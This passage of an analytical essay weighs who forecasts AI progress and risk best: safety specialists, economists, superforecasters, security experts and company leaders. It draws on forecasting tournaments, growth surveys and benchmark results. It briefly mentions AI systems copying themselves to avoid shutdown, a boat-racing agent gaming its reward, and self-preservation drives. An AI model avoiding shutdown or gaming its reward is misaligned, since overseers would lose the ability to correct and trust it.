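The participants found few good cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by only about 5%. Much-discussed questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weaker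 cruxes.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main sources of it: how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Safety specialists directly study how AI systems develop dangerous goals. They may also know a lot about the other three questions, but so may other AI researchers about the pace of AI progress, experts on biological weapons about the difficulty of killing everyone, and political scientists about society's response. A specialist could therefore be right about how AI systems acquire dangerous goals and still badly misjudge the probability of extinction.

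The two groups also began from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to forecast. The same distrust could apply to Yudkowsky's example in the 2012 dispute, which draws a conclusion about a machine that nobody could build from that machine's equations. A person could follow every step of that argument and still reasonably doubt how far it applies to real systems.

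The lack of movement counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, in which sceptics merely haven't heard the arguments. Yudkowsky's own version, in which safety is a skill that takes years to acquire, is still compatible with the result, because 80 hours of reading and debate wouldn't be enough to teach it. However, almost no result could disprove his version, because a believer can always say that sceptics who remain unconvinced needed more time.

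The results fit the selection explanation well but don't confirm it. The concerned participants mostly kept their views under pressure, which we'd expect if they held those views before they became specialists, but also if they had good reasons for them. The institute had also deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most. We also can't learn much about AI researchers from the project, since nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts.

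For each group of participants, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. Taking cues from peers may be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. But if many people in a group wait for one another to change their minds, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who judged independently.

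### Have experiments given the specialists feedback?

The safety specialists of 2012 lacked the feedback that reliable expert judgement depends on, but specialists now have real systems to study.

Some of the feedback supports the safety specialists. Gates describes an experiment in which designers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but it circled in one corner of the course, collecting bonuses that kept reappearing. Like AIXI, the system pursued what it was rewarded for rather than what its designers intended, although the boat earned its points within the game and didn't seize control of the score. But many of the researchers Gates interviewed already accepted that AI systems behave this way, so the result doesn't show that specialists know something the others don't.

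For feedback to show that, it has to concern something on which the two groups expected different results. Field's survey gives some idea of where they differ. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
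| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers' averages come from ten people at most, so small differences mean nothing. The groups gave similar answers on self-preservation, and 51% of the whole sample expected such drives to emerge, although most respondents knew little about instrumental convergence. If an AI system tries to avoid being shut down in an experiment, it will therefore confirm what about half of the other respondents expected, as well as what the specialists did. An incident in which people seriously tried to turn a system off and failed would be much better evidence of who had judged the danger better. So would the arrival of AGI through existing methods, which the safety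 researchers thought more likely than the others did.

In 2022 Gates said that the systems of the time weren't showing incentives of this kind, and thought that they couldn't yet reason well enough. Tests on stronger systems can therefore provide evidence that earlier tests couldn't. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics in the 2023 project would change their views after real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of further progress passed without such abilities appearing.

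A laboratory test can show that a system will copy itself when it gets the chance, but not that it would defeat the people trying to stop it or that governments would respond too late. The two groups disagreed about those things as well.

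## Are economists and other social scientists better judges of AI's effects?

Many of the questions people ask AI researchers are about society, such as whether governments would respond in time to a dangerous AI system. Economists, historians and security analysts study how societies adapt to new technologies and cope with disasters. If building a technology teaches people little about its consequences, these outsiders may judge AI's effects better than the people who build it.

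### The baker and the cake industry

Knowing how to train neural networks doesn't mean knowing how cheap machine labour would affect wages. Similarly, a baker can make excellent cakes without knowing how many cakes people will buy in twenty years, or how eating them will affect the nation's health. An economist could probably estimate the first better, and an epidemiologist the second. The comparison is a little unfair to AI researchers, because they have more distinctive information about their product than bakers have about cakes.

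Critics have made a similar complaint about the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists met to decide how research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, could proceed safely. According to the critics, nearly all the relevant experts there worked on recombinant DNA themselves, and the organisers failed to include epidemiologists and other health specialists. Yet one of the main worries was that an accidentally created disease might spread, which is the kind of problem epidemiologists study. Some lawyers did attend and apparently had a large effect. If the critics are right about who attended, the biologists lacked relevant advice, but that doesn't show that they made a worse decision.

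One reply to the baker argument is that it works only because cakes are simple, so an economist who has never baked still knows what a cake is. With AI, outsiders have to predict the effects of something that doesn't exist yet, and they may understand it too poorly for their methods to apply. An economist who pictures a better chatbot will draw lessons from spreadsheets and the internet. Those lessons could mislead if the system can also do the new jobs that earlier technologies left for people. The baker argument partly fails even for cakes, because machines took over much of the baking, and a good forecast of the industry would have needed someone who understood the machines.

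A survey can partly get round the outsiders' ignorance by telling them what AI will be able to do and asking what would follow.

### Three versions of 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 69 economists, 52 "AI experts", 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, so nearly half don't build AI.

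Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
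- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes months or even days, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions don't say how widely people use it, so respondents had to judge adoption for themselves. These are the average probabilities they gave:

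| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists expected almost the same AI progress as the AI experts did. Individual economists differed from one another much more than the two groups did. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a 60% chance or more, and another quarter gave it less than 17%.

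Respondents also forecast American economic growth, both overall and within each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth, in per cent. Growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025.

| Group | Years | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| | 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
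| AI experts | 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| | 2045–2049 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| | 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2025–2029 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| | 2045–2049 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The economists put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected economic growth to stay about the same. Their most common explanation was that adoption takes time, as it did with electricity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

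The economists' overall forecast is less cautious than it looks, because many other forecasters expect growth to slow. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029 are between 1.9% and 2.1%. Two forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%, while the economists forecast 2.5%. Every group's median is far below the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI discuss. Even in the economists' rapid scenario, growth is similar to that of the 1951–1973 boom, when it averaged about 4%.

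### Progress or effects?

The largest gap between economists and AI experts concerns the late 2040s. To find out where it comes from, weight each group's growth forecasts by the probabilities it gave to the scenarios:

economists: 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.59%

AI experts: 0.381 × 2.6 + 0.459 × 4.0 + 0.161 × 5.3 ≈ 3.68%

The gap is 1.09 percentage points. Now suppose the economists adopt the AI experts' probabilities but keep their own growth forecasts:

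0.381 × 2.0 + 0.459 × 2.8 + 0.161 × 3.5 ≈ 2.61%.

That closes only 0.02 points of the gap, or about 2%. The rest comes from the two groups expecting different growth after the same AI progress. If the AI experts adopt the economists' probabilities instead, their figure falls to 3.64%, which closes just under 4% of the gap.

This calculation is rough because it combines average probabilities with median growth forecasts. The AI experts' own overall median was 3.0%, not 3.68%. A more serious problem is that the scenarios stop at 2030. An AI expert might expect slow progress until then but superhuman machines by 2040, and so forecast high growth for the late 2040s even in the slow scenario. The calculation would wrongly count that as a belief about AI's effects rather than its rate of progress. This problem hardly affects the forecasts for 2025–2029, where the same method attributes about 5%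 of the gap to AI progress, but that gap is only 0.38 percentage points.

Karger and colleagues did a related analysis of disagreement among the economists themselves. They divided the variance of the growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into parts:

| Source of the variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
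| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) praises the study and quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is too high, because nearly all of the variance between scenarios comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, rather than from disagreement among them.

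The analysis has a weakness, which is that it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Two economists may agree about the chance of rapid progress but disagree about which of the other two is likelier, and the analysis counts this as disagreement about effects. It can't explain much of the 16.1%, though. Take an extreme case in which, leaving rapid progress aside, half the economists are certain of slow progress and half of moderate. Using the median forecasts of 2.0% and 2.6%, each half is 0.3 points from the average, which gives a variance of 0.09. The total variance is about 2.23, and the chance that progress isn't rapid is 0.86, so the share is

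0.86 × 0.09 ÷ 2.23 ≈ 3.5%.

Respondents may also have pictured different things from the same description. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person could imagine AI that barely fits it and another AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues concede this but think it mattered little, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

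Tom Cunningham concluded in a 2025 review of growth forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The two findings may both be right, since they concern different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations.

### How far to trust the economists

Even if the dispute is mostly about economic effects, siding with the economists doesn't settle it, because they disagree with one another. Among the studies that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu calculates that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while in one of Anton Korinek's models productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Part of the difference is that the optimists and sceptics apply similar theories to very different assumptions about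 AI. The economists in the survey were also unsure of their own forecasts. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, their median range, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure, ran from 1% to 7%. The AI experts' 5.3% falls well inside that range.

The sample also has problems. Only two of the 69 economists came from the study's category of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the discipline's top five journals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, nevertheless describes them as "leading economists". The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and continent had little effect, but people who did not respond may still differ from those who did, as in the surveys of AI researchers.

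Respondents may also have relied too much on the historical data displayed prominently on the survey's forecasting page, as Karger and colleagues suggest. Such data are a good guide if AI resembles earlier technologies, but the reply to the baker argument gives reason to doubt that it does. Shared reliance on these data may also help to explain why the public's forecasts for 2025–2029 were so close to the economists'.

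A shorter version of the survey in February 2026 included 51 computer scientists, and their answers are the most interesting for the baker argument. They were slightly *less* confident of rapid progress than the 54 economists in that sample, with a median of 15% against 20%. But if rapid progress did happen, they expected growth of 5.0% in 2025–2029, while the economists expected 3.0%. For 2050 they expected only 50% of adults to be working or looking for work, against the economists' 55%. So the people with the most technical knowledge differed from the economists chiefly about the economy. They may have underestimated how slowly firms change, or they may have understood better what such machines could do. The forecasts alone can't tell us which. (The institute plans to find out in time which groups were most accurate.)

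Economists can also arrive at very high growth estimates when they start from different assumptions. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, model a future in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year. This doesn't directly contradict the 3.3% that economists gave for rapid progress, because Jones and colleagues assume that AI is doing the work, whereas Karger and colleagues specified only that it could. Much of the difference between the two figures may therefore depend on how quickly AI is adopted, which economists and managers probably know more about than AI researchers do.

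These growth figures don't measure the risk of catastrophe. A person whose median forecast is 3.5% growth can still put the chance of disaster at one in ten, because unlikely extremes barely affect a median. One economist in the study warned that rapid progress could lead to a loss of control that destroyed most of human civilisation. Economists' moderate forecasts are therefore not evidence that AI safety specialists are wrong about extinction.

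### Cowen's national security specialists

The outsiders best placed to judge AI's large dangers may be people who work on other large dangers. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in a 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in *Who are the real AI experts?* on Marginal Revolution, a blog he writes for. He argued that national security specialists deal with serious risks all the time and have studied how destructive acts can spread through a society and its economy. If AI were as dangerous as its critics claimed, he reasoned, some of these specialists should have been resigning to warn the public, but he hadn't seen "a flood of protests".

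The first half of the argument is persuasive. Anyone estimating whether terrorists could use AI to build a weapon, or whether a rival state would honour an agreement to slow down, should want to hear from such people. Their silence is weaker evidence. If 300 of 1,000 specialists were seriously worried, and one in a hundred of those resigned in public, there would be only three resignations, which is not a flood. Others might be unable to discuss their work, or might think they could do more good by staying. Cowen was also writing in May 2023, when many specialists had not had much time to examine the newest systems.

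Their experience also may not apply to every danger. Most of it concerns human enemies, whose aims and limits are fairly familiar, so it is less useful for judging whether a machine would develop dangerous goals of its own. Cowen suggested that the specialists might be calm because they are used to living with serious risks. Their calm could reflect good judgement or a habit formed by risks of a different kind.

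Cowen admitted that his own view rested on prior beliefs that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, that national rivalries will persist, and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He thought AI's critics began from different beliefs, for example that societies are fragile and that AI systems could easily coordinate with one another. He then asked who is an expert at deciding between such beliefs. His question also weakens his appeal to national security specialists, since their calm may only reflect beliefs like his. But researchers can partly study some of these beliefs. Historians can examine how well societies recovered from past shocks, and computer scientists can test whether AI systems coordinate.

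### Jobs, according to experts and the public

Polls on AI's effect on jobs show a wide gap between experts and everyone else, but the experts polled are often people who work on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares two surveys that the Pew Research Center conducted in the United States in 2024. One questioned 5,410 adults, and the other questioned 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI-related conferences and whose work involved AI.

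| Over the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |

The AI experts know more about the technology, but they didn't have to know about labour markets to be selected. A paralegal may have a better idea than a conference speaker of which tasks a law firm would hand over to a machine. The public might equally be reacting to alarming news, and the poll can't separate the two explanations.

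Karger and colleagues, by contrast, found that the public expected 58% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 55% for economists and 54% for AI experts. The labour force includes people looking for work, so someone can expect many job losses without expecting this figure to fall much. Respondents also had historical data and several hours to think. The public's pessimism about jobs may therefore depend a good deal on how a survey asks the question.

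Economists and the public disagreed far more about policy than about the economy's future. A government job guarantee had the support of 14% of the economists, compared with 57% of the public. Yet the economists expected the guarantee to do more to keep people in the labour force than any of the other five policies in the survey. They presumably objected to its cost or side effects, and some of that objection may reflect different values rather than greater knowledge.

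## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately so far?

Economists, AI researchers and generalist forecasters can each claim to understand part of AI's future. Comparing their judgement directly requires asking them the same questions and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and has scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

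### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts. Hadshar, in a companion post on when AGI might arrive, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. For questions about AI, the institute reports the AI specialists separately as "domain experts".

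Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they reviewed another team's forecasts and reasons. The institute paid for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results. Counting every cause, the median domain expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The two groups were furthest apart on AI:

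| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |

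Bostrom is a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, and the organisers used his opinion to settle whether AGI exists. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many expert fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

Both groups thought AGI would probably arrive this century, so that question explains little of their disagreement about extinction. Suppose AI could only cause extinction after AGI arrived. The superforecasters' figures would then imply a 0.38 ÷ 74.8 ≈ 0.5% chance of extinction given AGI, and the AI experts' figures 3 ÷ 87 ≈ 3.4%. The experts' number is still almost seven times higher. (This is rough, because it divides one median by another.)

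The AI experts' figures for AGI and economic growth in the table come from only five people, and their date for advanced AI comes from nine. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered the growth question, and their median was 5%, compared with 25% in the tournament. The superforecasters' median was 3%. One of the most striking gaps in the table therefore almost disappears in a larger sample, although nobody was paid for accuracy in the later survey.

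### Four months of argument

The two sides exchanged arguments for four months and hardly changed their minds. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. It would be less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But the difference between long-term and short-term forecasts could also arise because evidence about 2100 is much thinner than evidence about 2024, which leaves more room for honest disagreement.

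The format is unlikely to have helped. Participants who commented on the announcement describe discussing difficult subjects in comment threads with about a dozen people, most of them anonymous. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of their own forecast in the meantime.

About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Around 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who agreed to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the tournament's AI experts aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, and a good score for them wouldn't show that AI researchers in general forecast well.

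### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four AI results that surprised both groups. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each result.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
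| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on all four results, but both groups did far worse than if they had answered 50% every time. If each result counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the domain experts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

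The superforecasters were more accurate than the domain experts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the domain experts 0.60 million. The domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

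Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Tetlock found much the same with political experts two decades earlier.

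Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But the median was no more accurate than the rule that extends the trend.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy scores therefore don't support either the view that AI will probably destroy humanity or the view that the idea is absurd.

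### One surprise counted four times

The four AI results look like strong evidence for the domain experts. For each result, divide the probability they gave it by the probability the superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The evidence would then favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the results weren't independent. Language models improved at mathematics, general knowledge and reading during the same three years, largely because companies trained bigger models and found better ways to train them. A forecaster would have had a good chance of getting all four results right if they expected that general improvement, and would have missed all four if they underestimated it.

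In the extreme case, the four results count as one surprise, and the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The true ratio is presumably between the extremes, since winning an Olympiad medal takes abilities that a multiple-choice test doesn't. It is hard to say where, and more benchmarks from the same years wouldn't help much.

### A panel that answers every month

The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that began work in June 2025. The researchers chose experts for their prominence, which is easier to establish than accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. They looked for the people policymakers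 would be most likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists.

Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. A superforecaster here is someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Sarma and colleagues see an advantage in surveying the same people repeatedly rather than drawing a new sample each time, because it may reveal which experts change their minds appropriately when new evidence arrives.

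In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

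The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the first step. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the points for 2050 and 2065, so the year with even odds is about 2057. (Summaries of LEAP can lose other details too: Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the institute's account of an earlier round.)

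### A forecast for December, nearly overtaken in May

The same survey asked about AI systems' time horizons, which the testing organisation METR measures on software tasks. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours.

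On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already higher than the public's forecast for the end of December. It was 18 minutes below the experts' forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

The panel had expected the record to take more than eight months to slightly more than double, but it doubled in less than three weeks. The speed of that jump is weak evidence of the underlying pace, because the record changes only when METR publishes a result for a new model. But the forecasts were for the end of the year, and it seems very likely that a later model will beat this one by then.

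The superforecasters expected a system to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success sooner than the experts or the public did. Their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

### Todd's comparison

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Benjamin Todd writes about AGI and has sat on the LEAP panel since August 2025. He ranks superforecasters and the general public as the groups that underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he used:

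| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panellists lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above other groups' averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
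| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath result also overtook a longer forecast. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert had expected 75% by 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. On a steadily doubling curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds another two points will predict 6% when the curve leads to 8%, and the error will grow with each doubling.

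Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, and the median forecast among AI Impacts' December 2024 respondents was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally validated the result and may take years to do so.

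Much of the evidence comes from Todd's own record. He started with an article he had published in March 2025 and LEAP questions he had answered himself, then added revenue figures, the AI Impacts survey and some well-known public predictions. His article is useful partly because he is open about his mistakes. However, the forecasts are not a random sample of those made in early 2025, and a forecaster who had been writing about robots or hospitals might have chosen different ones. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that the world underestimated AI supports his earlier case.

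The timing matters even more, because Todd published in October 2026 and several of his questions run until the end of that year. A forecast that a score will be 30% in December is already wrong if the score passes 30% in July, but a forecast of 99% can't be proved wrong before December, however unrealistic it is. Suppose 50 such forecasts are too low and 50 are too high. By October, 30 of the low ones might have been proved wrong, but none of the high ones could have been. A tally of settled forecasts would then show 30 that were too low and none that were too high, even though the forecasters had no bias. Todd admits that his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it doesn't count as a miss yet.

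This can't explain everything he found. The FrontierMath score reached 40% a year before the date for which he had predicted 32%, and the four AI results from the XPT also exceeded most forecasts.

### An open survey that came close

Other forecasters were much more accurate on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates the AI 2025 forecasting survey, an open survey that collected forecasts of several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and fairly close on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair. They forecast 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their only large error was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage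 points too low.

The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI needs qualifying. These volunteers predicted 40% for the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists, asked later, predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. The volunteers may have known more about benchmarks, since people who seek out such a survey probably follow AI closely. They may also have started from a higher score. Epoch AI lists the starting score as 2%, but as 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and anyone who started from 24% had to predict a smaller rise to reach 40%.

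A good median can also hide poor individual forecasts. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer to each question. When he asked how well AI would do in programming contests by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them (Carlini, 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*). He saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who didn't.

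### The people who run AI companies

According to Todd, if a company leader predicted that something would happen within six months, you would have done pretty well to assume it would take six to 18 months. That record is better than the leaders' critics usually acknowledge, but several of the leaders' predictions have clearly failed.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Amodei's prediction didn't name a company, and most software comes from companies that don't build AI, so he could argue only that it came true inside Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026*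 (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves but edited what the models wrote.

One of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, the site is anonymous, and it collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest. It also includes a forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which didn't come from a company leader. Todd's list and the Ledger's support nearly opposite conclusions about the same period, partly because they contain different forecasts.

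Longer-range predictions are harder to defend. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, the critic Marcus accuses Amodei and Altman of quietly moving their deadlines. His example is a podcast from August 2023 in which Amodei put AGI two to three years away. Three years have passed, and no AI system fits the usual definitions of AGI. Todd's correction, which he derived from predictions about the next few months, would stretch Amodei's two to three years to anything between two and nine. Applying it to long forecasts therefore makes them nearly impossible to refute.

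Amodei judges his own record more favorably. In his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. A two-year error matters much more in a forecast about next year than in one about 2050.

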